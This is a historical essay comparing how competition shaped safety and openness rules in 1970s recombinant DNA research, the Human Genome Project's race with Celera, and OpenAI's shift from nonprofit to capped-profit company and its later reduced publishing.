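In November 1977 a Senate subcommittee under Adlai Stevenson III questioned Rutter and Boyer about the episode. Rutter testified that commercial interests had not driven the experiments. The judge in the patent case later compared his testimony with Goodman's notes and concluded that Rutter had not been candid. Investigations at UCSF and NIH ended with "no further action". NIH was harder on Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who had openly mocked the rules. It put his recombinant DNA grants on hold for five months over missing paperwork, then cleared him.

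Congress held hearings and considered more than a dozen bills, but passed none. Cook-Deegan thinks the outcome might have been different if the breach had come to light in the spring of 1977, when a strict law looked likely. By November scientists had lobbied hard against such a law, and evidence was growing that the experiments were safer than people had feared. The system relied on scientists to report their own mistakes, and keeping quiet about this one may therefore have spared the whole field from tighter regulation.

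NIH later loosened the rules, mainly because of evidence about the danger. The Asilomar restrictions stayed largely in place until the end of 1978. In January 1980, NIH relaxed the containment rules for many experiments with the weakened laboratory bacterium that about 80% of studies used, and let many scientists notify a local committee instead of NIH (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Tests completed in May 1977 had already shown that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest plasmids available. The experiments that broke the rule were probably safer than many that it allowed, but nobody had the data to prove that in January 1977.

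The breach does not seem to have decided the race either. NIH certified pBR322 on 7 July 1977. Ullrich had needed about six weeks from his first experiments to clone the gene, so he could have had it by the end of August if he had waited for certification. Gilbert's group cloned the same gene in the summer of 1978. The UCSF researchers could not have known that their lead was so long, but they knew that the ban in Cambridge had delayed Harvard by months.

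NIH had stricter rules for human genes, and both university groups went abroad to avoid the delay, UCSF to France and Harvard to a high-security laboratory in England. Harvard's attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the material, as The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reported. Genentech and its partners at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles produced human insulin first and announced it in September 1978. The strictest rules did not apply to their work because they had synthesized the gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from human cells. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, estimates in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the rules set the whole field back by two or three years at most.

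### The Bermuda principles and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. In February 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to release new stretches of sequence longer than 1,000 letters automatically, preferably within 24 hours. The promise was unusual because scientists normally kept their data until they had published a paper. John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States had already shared data in a similar way while working on the genome of a small worm. Sharing the data stopped laboratories from duplicating each other's work and let outsiders spot errors. Supporters also hoped it would keep companies from patenting human genes.

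On 9 May 1998 Perkin-Elmer, a maker of scientific instruments, and the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for $200 million to $250 million. The public project first worked out where large pieces of DNA belonged and then sequenced each piece. Venter planned to skip the mapping, break the whole genome into millions of fragments, and have computers put them together. Many experts doubted that this would work on a genome so large and repetitive. Celera and academic partners tried it first on the fruit fly and published that genome in March 2000.

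The public project responded quickly. Within a week the Wellcome Trust, the British charity that paid for Sulston's laboratory, increased its funding so that the laboratory could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. That October the project brought its finishing date forward by two years and planned a "working draft" that would cover at least 90% of the genome but have gaps and not always show the order of the pieces. Five months later it brought the draft's date forward too.

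| Date of plan | Working draft due | Finished sequence due |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | – | 2005 |
| October 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| **What happened** | **Announced June 2000, published February 2001** | **April 2003** |

Sulston and Waterston had proposed a faster, less exact version in the winter of 1994–95, but their colleagues had wanted higher accuracy. Celera's arrival led their colleagues to accept the faster version.

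### What Celera promised and delivered

In a June 1998 article in *Science*, Venter and colleagues promised to release data at least every three months and to publish the whole sequence at the end. They said the basic sequence would be available without restrictions on its use, and that Celera would seek patents on at most a few hundred genes.

Celera met its deadline about a year early. In June 2000 it announced a first assembly of the human genome, jointly with the public project, at a White House ceremony. It also put the fruit fly sequence in the public database. But it did not make the quarterly releases of human data, and sold access to subscribers instead. In October 1999 it said it had filed preliminary patent applications on about 6,500 genes or parts of genes, though such applications often do not lead to patents. Talks on merging the two efforts broke down in early 2000, mainly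 because Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights to the combined data for several years.

When Celera published its results in *Science* in February 2001, it kept the sequence on its own website. Academics could download up to a million letters a week for free if they agreed not to pass them on. Companies had to pay or accept limits on what they did with the data. Celera said that without these terms, competing database companies would resell its work. This was a reasonable commercial worry, but it was just as foreseeable in 1998, when the company made the promise. Celera gave its human data to the public database in 2005, after its subscription business had failed.

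The public project's fear of private control was at least partly right. In a 2013 paper, the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that the public project had sequenced first. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20 to 30%, even though the public project had released the sequences of all those genes by 2003.

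### Why the data stayed open

Publishing all its data daily put the public project at a disadvantage, because Celera could use the data too. Celera had planned to read each part of the genome about ten times, but it stopped at about five and added public data equivalent to roughly three more readings. A laboratory that cared only about finishing first would have had good reason to stop sharing.

The Human Genome Project's funders made it difficult to drop the commitment to release sequence data daily. NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for about 90% of the human sequencing, according to a 2018 history by Kathryn Maxson Jones, Rachel Ankeny and Robert Cook-Deegan, and by early 1998 they had made daily release a formal policy. Neither needed to earn money from the sequence. Germany, France and Japan had conflicting data policies and had to make exceptions to stay in the project. No single laboratory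 could drop the commitment on its own, whereas OpenAI could later decide by itself to publish less.

These arrangements can't be the whole explanation. The insulin researchers also had a written rule from their main funder, and they broke it even though it applied to their academic competitors in the United States too. One difference is that a breach at UCSF stayed secret for about seven months, whereas anyone could see within days if a genome laboratory had stopped posting data.

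Probably more important, openness was how the project countered Celera. The public scientists were trying to keep the genome free to use, and each stretch they released was harder for Celera to sell or patent. Withholding data might have helped them finish first, but it would have defeated the purpose. The insulin rule gave UCSF no such advantage and only made it wait. There are too few cases to say how much each factor mattered, and it would be risky to assume that a funder's rule would have survived if it had also made winning harder.

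Order and polish were easier for the Human Genome Project to give up because it could restore them later. It had already promised to finish the sequence by 2003, and its funders kept paying after the draft was released.

### Did the rush lower quality?

Critics on both sides said that the race had lowered the quality of the genome sequences. Maynard Olson, a geneticist on the public side, told Congress in June 1998 that Celera's method would leave more than 100,000 serious gaps. Both versions published in 2001 had more than 100,000 gaps, although many were short. In 2004 Xinwei She, Evan Eichler and colleagues showed that Celera's approach had also lost much of the DNA that occurs in several nearly identical copies.

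The public draft had about 150,000 gaps and covered roughly 90% of the part of the genome that contains most genes. The announcement in June 2000 had more to do with politics than with readiness. Sulston later wrote that the date was just one when both President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair were free. The project estimated that humans had 30,000 to 40,000 genes in 2001, but lowered this to 20,000 to 25,000 in 2004, partly because the draft had broken some genes into pieces that looked like separate genes. Some scientists had feared that nobody would pay for the dull work of finishing the genome once the politicians had celebrated.

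That fear proved wrong. The project declared the sequence complete in April 2003 and described it in detail the following year. It had 341 gaps and about one error in 100,000 letters, a tenth of the error rate allowed by the project's original standard. Researchers who relied on the draft had to put up with its mistakes for two or three years, but in the meantime they had most of the genome to work with.

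## 2015–2019: OpenAI moves from nonprofit to capped profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Its founders feared that Google would build AGI first and control it alone. They planned to share their research and operate without investors. By March 2019, OpenAI had set up a company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

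The founders' emails from these years are public because Elon Musk, one of the founders, later sued the others. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the emails in the court filings with those OpenAI published in its defence. Both sides chose emails that suited them, and some passages are redacted. But the founders wrote these emails to each other at the time, so they are better evidence of the founders' reasons than anything they said after the lawsuit began.

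### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, in 2014. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

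Altman did not say that Google was close or explain what it would do wrong. Musk later gave a reason, that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but he cited no evidence for it in the released emails.

The founders made several promises at the start. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", and he wanted researchers' pay not to depend on what they built. In November he planned bylaws that would require board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. According to a federal judge's summary in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the founding documents also said OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology and would not exist for anyone's private gain.

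Competition affected the budget even before the launch. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and said he would cover whatever others did not give. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, so the next day the founders raised everyone's salary by $100,000.

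### Less open as AI gets closer

Three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded his co-founders an email from a critic who argued that open-sourcing AI would not make it safe and might make it more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led the research, replied on 2 January 2016. He accepted that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came nearer, but that sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it attracted researchers, and Musk replied, "Yup".

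Sutskever supported openness because it helped recruitment, and secrecy because of safety, a concern that would have applied even if OpenAI had been well ahead of Google. Openness had helped the genome scientists compete with Celera until they finished, but Sutskever expected it to stop being useful to OpenAI. The founders thus already regarded the commitment to openness as temporary, while many outsiders thought it was the organisation's purpose. The founders did not hide this completely. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a fact checker at *Wired* saying that it might not always be best to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

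### Musk's rule about competitors

On 19 February 2016, about three weeks after DeepMind announced that its AlphaGo program had beaten a professional Go player, Musk wrote to OpenAI's founders that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He said it might not get past 50% in two to three years, "but it likely moves past 10%". He added that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

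The estimate is hard to test. Musk did not define a "deep mind", though he presumably meant something like AGI. He could have meant that DeepMind had a 10% chance of succeeding within three years, or that in three years people would put its chances of ever succeeding above 10%. Sutskever replied the same day that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas".

Musk used his rule to argue for hiring better researchers and working with more urgency. If he had overestimated DeepMind, OpenAI would have lost little more than some money. Using the rule to decide whether to drop safeguards is much riskier, because overestimating a rival can lead an organisation to raise the total risk, as in the first section's worked example.

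### Counting chips

In that same exchange, Sutskever had told Musk that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than ideas. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Researchers could now combine hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI systems, in a single experiment, so he thought the smallest cluster a serious competitor needed had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

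On 12 July, when OpenAI had 600 GPUs, he estimated that Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, had around 100,000 and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. By his estimate, DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo.

Sutskever had worked at Google Brain until 2015, so he probably had some basis for these figures, but he gave no sources or margin of error. He also mentioned that heavy use at Google Brain reduced DeepMind's quotas, so Google's laboratories were competing for chips, and the total overstates what any one project could use. Still, with a gap of more than 160 to 1, Google clearly had far more hardware even if the figures were quite inaccurate.

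Sutskever also made a separate argument about money in the email. He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Musk was then giving $5 million a quarter, so his donations alone would have roughly covered both costs. Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially later, and thought AGI might require up to $10 billion of it. He wanted OpenAI to do more than catch up, and listed "an overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things it needed.

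### China as another reason

On 21 July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company working on AI and hardware in 2018, and become a government project at some later date.

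This plan was already under discussion before Musk sent the article about China. On 13 July, Brockman reported Musk's view that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and added that he and Sutskever agreed. On 20 July, the day before Musk sent the article, Sutskever's regular update listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the next tasks. Musk himself described the news as "another" reason for the change.

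Musk feared that China would take OpenAI's work. That was a reason to improve security or publish less, but not to become a for-profit company, which is no harder to steal from than a nonprofit.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that evening that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the lab's own win "the triggering event".

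### Who would control the company

The founders negotiated the terms of a new for-profit company for the next six weeks. Musk wanted more than half of the equity and to be chief executive. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected his influence on the board to fall to about a quarter as it grew. Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the venture. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

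On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been wrong to keep quiet about several important concerns. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Brockman and Sutskever shared that fear, and concluded that it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. They told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive.

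Brockman and Sutskever raised what was probably the best challenge anyone inside OpenAI made to the argument. The founders had assumed that a rival would do more harm than they would, and the two asked whether that would still be true of OpenAI after the change. If the danger was one man controlling AGI, beating DeepMind would achieve very little with another man in control of OpenAI.

Musk replied that he had had enough. He said the others could leave and start their own company or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed themselves. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

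### The donation route

Musk's threat mattered because he was supplying about 70% of the cash, according to Brockman's later notes. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs when Musk withheld funds.

On 22 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and the others, summarised a conversation with Altman. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions and was unsure about more. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation Open Philanthropy, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes that Open Philanthropy had already given OpenAI $30 million that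 year.

Brockman's notes from 6 November, which OpenAI published at greater length in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), indicate how much money the laboratory needed. He wrote "upper bound, $150M for 2018" and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He and Sutskever ranked a public benefit corporation with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something new below both.

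If Karnofsky had provided funding and Altman had raised his tens of millions, donations would have covered most or all of OpenAI's 2018 costs, but not the $10 billion that the founders expected to need eventually. Musk, who had experience asking donors for money, told them that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that figure.

According to OpenAI, in mid-January 2018 Musk congratulated the other founders on a successful fundraising effort and supported a plan to raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public. Altman reported that members of the safety team had many concerns about the plan. By the end of the month, Musk and the other founders no longer favored it.

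Brockman also had personal reasons to prefer a company. A court order on FindLaw quotes a private note from September 2017 in which he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". OpenAI accuses Musk of picking misleading snippets from these notes, and the longer extracts do contain much sincere worry about the mission. Brockman's wish to get rich was a reason for someone without a stake to check the estimate of computing costs, though it does not make the estimate wrong.

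### "Certain failure" and 83 papers

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, sent Musk a chart showing how many papers each institution had submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had between 20 and 30 each. Karpathy called this "an imperfect measure", because not every company prioritized publishing, but thought it indicative.

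That afternoon Musk forwarded the message to the other founders. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that, without immediate and dramatic action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

The chart could not support that. It counted submissions, including rejected ones, and a large company will submit more papers than a small one even if its researchers are no better. It also did not measure how close Google was to AGI. Brockman pointed out that night that it was a poor measure of OpenAI in particular, because OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. He expected its rate of accepted papers per author to be the highest in the field. He proposed counting major demonstrations of working systems instead. By his count there had been two in five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota program. This measure favored OpenAI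 about as much as the chart favored Google, since Brockman had put DeepMind's Atari work and several other famous results in a separate category.

Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to change course, and he wanted a large expansion. But he also wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

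Later that night Karpathy made a much better case, based on money. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and might now be spending half a billion a year. Google's parent company had earned about $20 billion in 2016 and could easily afford it. Karpathy suspected that computing power would be necessary for AGI and possibly even sufficient. If OpenAI could not match Google's scale, its open research might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any published advance and run it on more machines. He doubted that turning OpenAI into a for-profit would help, because building a product would distract the researchers and investors might push them in the wrong direction. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and saw no other way to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

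Musk called this "exactly right". He and Karpathy both worked for Tesla, which would have gained a research laboratory. The other founders refused, and Musk left the board on 20 February.

The emails contain three claims that the founders tended to treat as one. The first is that Google was close to AGI, and the only evidence anyone offered for it was DeepMind's general progress. The second is that Google was ahead of OpenAI, which the chip estimates supported well but the conference papers supported only weakly. The third is that OpenAI needed much more capital, which followed mostly from the cost of computing and could have been true even if Google had not existed.

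But the need for capital was urgent only because of the rival. A laboratory with no competitor could have spread the same spending over more years. So evidence that AGI would be expensive was not enough to show that OpenAI had to give up its nonprofit structure soon.

### The Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles. The company said it was concerned about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

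This commitment depends on competitors' progress. Organisations normally treat a rival's progress as a reason to speed up, but OpenAI promised that in some cases it would treat it as a reason to stop. If the leaders took the clause seriously, it would also discourage exaggeration of rivals' progress, because anyone who said that a careful rival was about to succeed would be arguing for OpenAI to give up its own project.

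But under the clause, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and the Charter named no outsider who could check. Brockman and Sutskever had recently agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create a dictatorship, so they would probably not have counted DeepMind as value-aligned, even though it was the rival most likely to qualify on progress. OpenAI also did not say who would estimate the rival's chance of success or how.

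Two other passages in the Charter pointed in the opposite direction. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which gave it a lasting reason to keep up with the leaders. It also expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, which made public policy of a view Sutskever had expressed privately in January 2016.

OpenAI repeated the stop-and-assist promise in 2019 and cited it again as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It never announced that any project had met the promise's condition. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 left the promise out (Euronews, 2026).

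### The capped-profit company

OpenAI had been renting machines from Google, the rival it feared. On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI was arranging to move its computing to Microsoft. He also wrote that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". He may have been counting on new investors, since he had been planning the new company for months.

Nine days later, Musk wrote that he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" without "a dramatic change in execution and resources". He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." The unredacted part of the email contains no new evidence about Google.

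On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a *capped-profit company* that limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising money and serving the mission. OpenAI did not name any rival. In a draft that Altman had sent Musk five days earlier, OpenAI attributed its faster pace to "the exponential growth of compute investments in the field". The published version instead cited OpenAI's own experience that the most impressive systems used the most computing power.

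Vice's *OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity now includes seeking profit* cites a *Wired* report that OpenAI moved to a capped-profit structure to compete with groups such as DeepMind.

The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A year earlier Altman had been considering a limit of 50 times. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could own stakes in the company, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that the Charter came first.

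An ordinary start-up would not have had these restrictions, but the limit was so high that it would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. Investors had to receive the full amount before the nonprofit got any of the remaining profit, and an OpenAI representative later testified that this amount was "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit also transferred all its employees and almost all its intellectual property to the company.

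Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked what would stop OpenAI from going further, for instance by raising its cap on investors' returns from 100 times their investment to 1,000 times. OpenAI had said that it expected lower caps in later rounds, and at first it kept to this. According to the court order on FindLaw, Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 with a cap of 20 times, and $2 billion in 2021 with a cap of six times. It invested another $10 billion in January 2023, also with a cap of six times, but this cap would grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in less than four years.

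OpenAI was less consistent about products. In the draft, Altman wrote that the company was open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing". OpenAI cut this from the published announcement and said that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. Four months later, Microsoft obtained an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could not make that model open source during the year. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that there was no contradiction, because OpenAI could choose what to license and would refuse anything contrary to the mission.

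### How the forecasts turned out

The table lists the main forecasts in the emails that later events can test.

| Date | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Musk: DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" likely passes 10% | 2018–19 | It did not build AGI, which hardly counts against a 10% estimate |
| July 2017 | Sutskever: a physical robot hand solves a Rubik's Cube | September 2017 | Two years late, and unreliable |
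| July 2017 | Sutskever: robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Wrong |
| July 2017 | Sutskever: AI proves a long-standing theorem and consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Both happened, but at least five years late |
| July 2017 | Sutskever: convincing chatbots, though none that pass the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right |
| July 2017 | Sutskever: enough computing for a chance of AGI by 2021, and the right algorithm two to four years later | 2023–25 | OpenAI had not announced AGI by the end of 2025 |
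| January 2018 | Karpathy: only Tesla could lead to Google-scale capital | 2028 | Wrong by 2023 |
| January 2018 | Brockman: OpenAI on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" | January 2021 | Wrong |
| January 2018 | Musk: "certain failure" without dramatic action | None | Wrong about certainty |
| December 2018 | Musk: 0% chance of relevance without a dramatic change | None | Doubtful after GPT-2, but the change happened |

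Musk's last two forecasts are hard to judge because both were conditional. OpenAI did get far more money, so its later success does not show what would have happened without that money. By May 2026, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2018, Karpathy had described Google as an $800 billion company that OpenAI could not hope to match.

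GPT-2 is the best test of the forecasts because it came before OpenAI changed its structure. OpenAI published this language model, which could write several coherent paragraphs, in February 2019, seven weeks after Musk's "0%" forecast and nearly a month before it announced the new company. The nonprofit had therefore produced one of the most influential AI systems of the decade without billions of dollars a year. It had built GPT-2 on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Karpathy had warned that open research would help the bigger laboratory, but in this case the smaller one gained more. A demonstration of GPT-2 was also enough for Bill Gates to approve Microsoft's investment, according to Wink's notes on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

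GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it after Microsoft had invested. This fits Musk's view that OpenAI needed a change in resources to be relevant, though it is less clear how large a change it needed. The cloud company Lambda estimated that the final training run would have cost about $5 million at low market prices, but staff, experiments and failed runs would have cost much more. Manheim writes in *How OpenAI* that OpenAI was "effectively alone" in large language models through 2021, while DeepMind led in systems that learn by trial and error. This slightly overstates OpenAI's lead, since Google also had strong language models, but OpenAI was certainly relevant.

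Sutskever was too optimistic about almost every date, but he was right that computing power would drive progress. That forecast mattered most to the decision about capital, and if anything he underestimated the cost. By January 2023, Microsoft alone had agreed to invest $13 billion, more than the upper end of his estimate for AGI hardware.

### Was it the only way to stay relevant?

Altman defended the change in a message to Musk in October 2022, writing that "We saw no alternative to a structure change" given how much capital OpenAI needed and its wish to keep a way of giving AGI to humanity. According to the blog post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Musk had given the nonprofit under $45 million and everyone else together had given over $90 million, while the founders thought they would need billions of dollars a year. Fortune (2025) adds that Microsoft and other backers were not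 willing to donate such sums and wanted a return.

In October 2019 Altman said OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, compared this with United Way, a charity that said it raised $4.6 billion a year. A laboratory with about 100 employees and no product was unlikely to raise that much.

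The defence is strong for the years after 2022 but weaker for March 2019, when OpenAI had enough money for about two years by Altman's account and had just built GPT-2. The founders could have spent that time seeking large donations, with better results to show than in 2017. They might well have failed, and might also have lost researchers, because a nonprofit could not offer shares and Google could pay several times as much. But nobody had shown that two more years as a nonprofit would make OpenAI irrelevant.

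Part of the shortage also arose because Musk did not keep his promise to make up the rest of the $1 billion. The nonprofit received about $135 million in all. The full $1 billion would have covered Brockman's upper estimate for 2018 more than six times over, but not the cost of the systems OpenAI built later.

Musk argued in his lawsuit that the others had betrayed the nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether he was right (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

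The defence also assumes that OpenAI had to stay relevant. OpenAI had said in its Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. It could have remained a smaller laboratory that worked on safety and published its results. The founders rejected this because they thought safety research and policy advice would not be enough without a leading position in the technology. They may have been right, but neither the chip counts nor the 83 papers could settle a claim about influence.

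## 2019–2025: publishing less and testing faster

In February 2019, a month before it announced the capped-profit company, OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, saying people might misuse it. By 2025 the leading AI companies were withholding far more information, often for commercial reasons, and OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

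OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI released only the smallest version and withheld the other three, along with the training data and code. It feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, spam and phishing messages, or to impersonate others online. OpenAI also quoted its Charter's warning that it would publish less, a change Sutskever had foreseen in 2016.

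OpenAI knew that other researchers could build the same model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and give everyone else time to prepare. It then released the larger versions one at a time, in May, August and November 2019, while outside partners studied the risks. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the largest version's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the next largest version's 6.72. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" by November.

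OpenAI treated other groups' progress as a reason to publish more, because secrecy does little to prevent misuse once others have the same technology. One of its reasons for releasing the second-smallest version in May was that many others could already train something similar. By August it knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. A company protecting a commercial lead tends to publish less when competitors make progress.

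The start-up Hugging Face and the developers of GROVER, a similar model, copied OpenAI's caution and held back the largest versions of their models. Others thought OpenAI had handled the matter badly. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board should decide who gets early access to a model, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported bad results.

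When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published a long paper that gave the model's size, its design and the sources of its training data, but it never released the model. Customers had to use it through OpenAI's servers, and soon had to pay. OpenAI said it chose this arrangement because the income would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. That September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying technology.

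The third reason is a real advantage of controlled access, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Controlled access works only if the developer keeps the model secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers began offering it through their own servers. But OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons to choose paid access even if nobody had misused a language model.

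### GPT-4 and DeepMind's papers

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data or training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI said it planned to share more with outsiders who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness, but did not name them. Sutskever told *The Verge* that week that competition was, for now, a more important reason than safety, though he expected this to change.

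Google DeepMind, which Google had formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, later tightened its own rules. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Papers about generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine Google publishing the transformer papers now. OpenAI had built GPT-2 on the transformer design, so Google had some reason to think that it had lost a lead by publishing.

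DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing badly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

### Dangerous or commercially useful?

A company can usually give both a safety reason and a commercial reason for keeping something secret. One way to judge which matters more is to ask who could use the material and what they could do with it.

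| What the company held back | Could it help someone do harm? | Could it help a competitor? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's larger versions (2019) | Possibly, by making fake news and spam cheaper | A little, but OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 |
| The GPT-3 model (2020) | Possibly, in the same ways | Yes, because OpenAI was selling access |
| GPT-4's size, hardware, data and methods (2023) | Mainly someone able to train a similar model | Yes |
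| DeepMind's "strategic" papers (2025) | It depends on the paper | Yes |
| Poor results for Google's own models (2025) | Rarely | Mainly in marketing |

Withholding GPT-2 looks like a safety decision, and withholding the poor results looks like an attempt to protect Google's reputation. OpenAI's reasons for withholding details of GPT-4's training are harder to judge. Knowing how many chips OpenAI used would not help a spammer, but it would help another company train a similar model. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to withhold the number, and also a safety reason if that company might be careless. Anthropic made a version of the safety argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where it explained that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable because it does not want to speed up AI progress.

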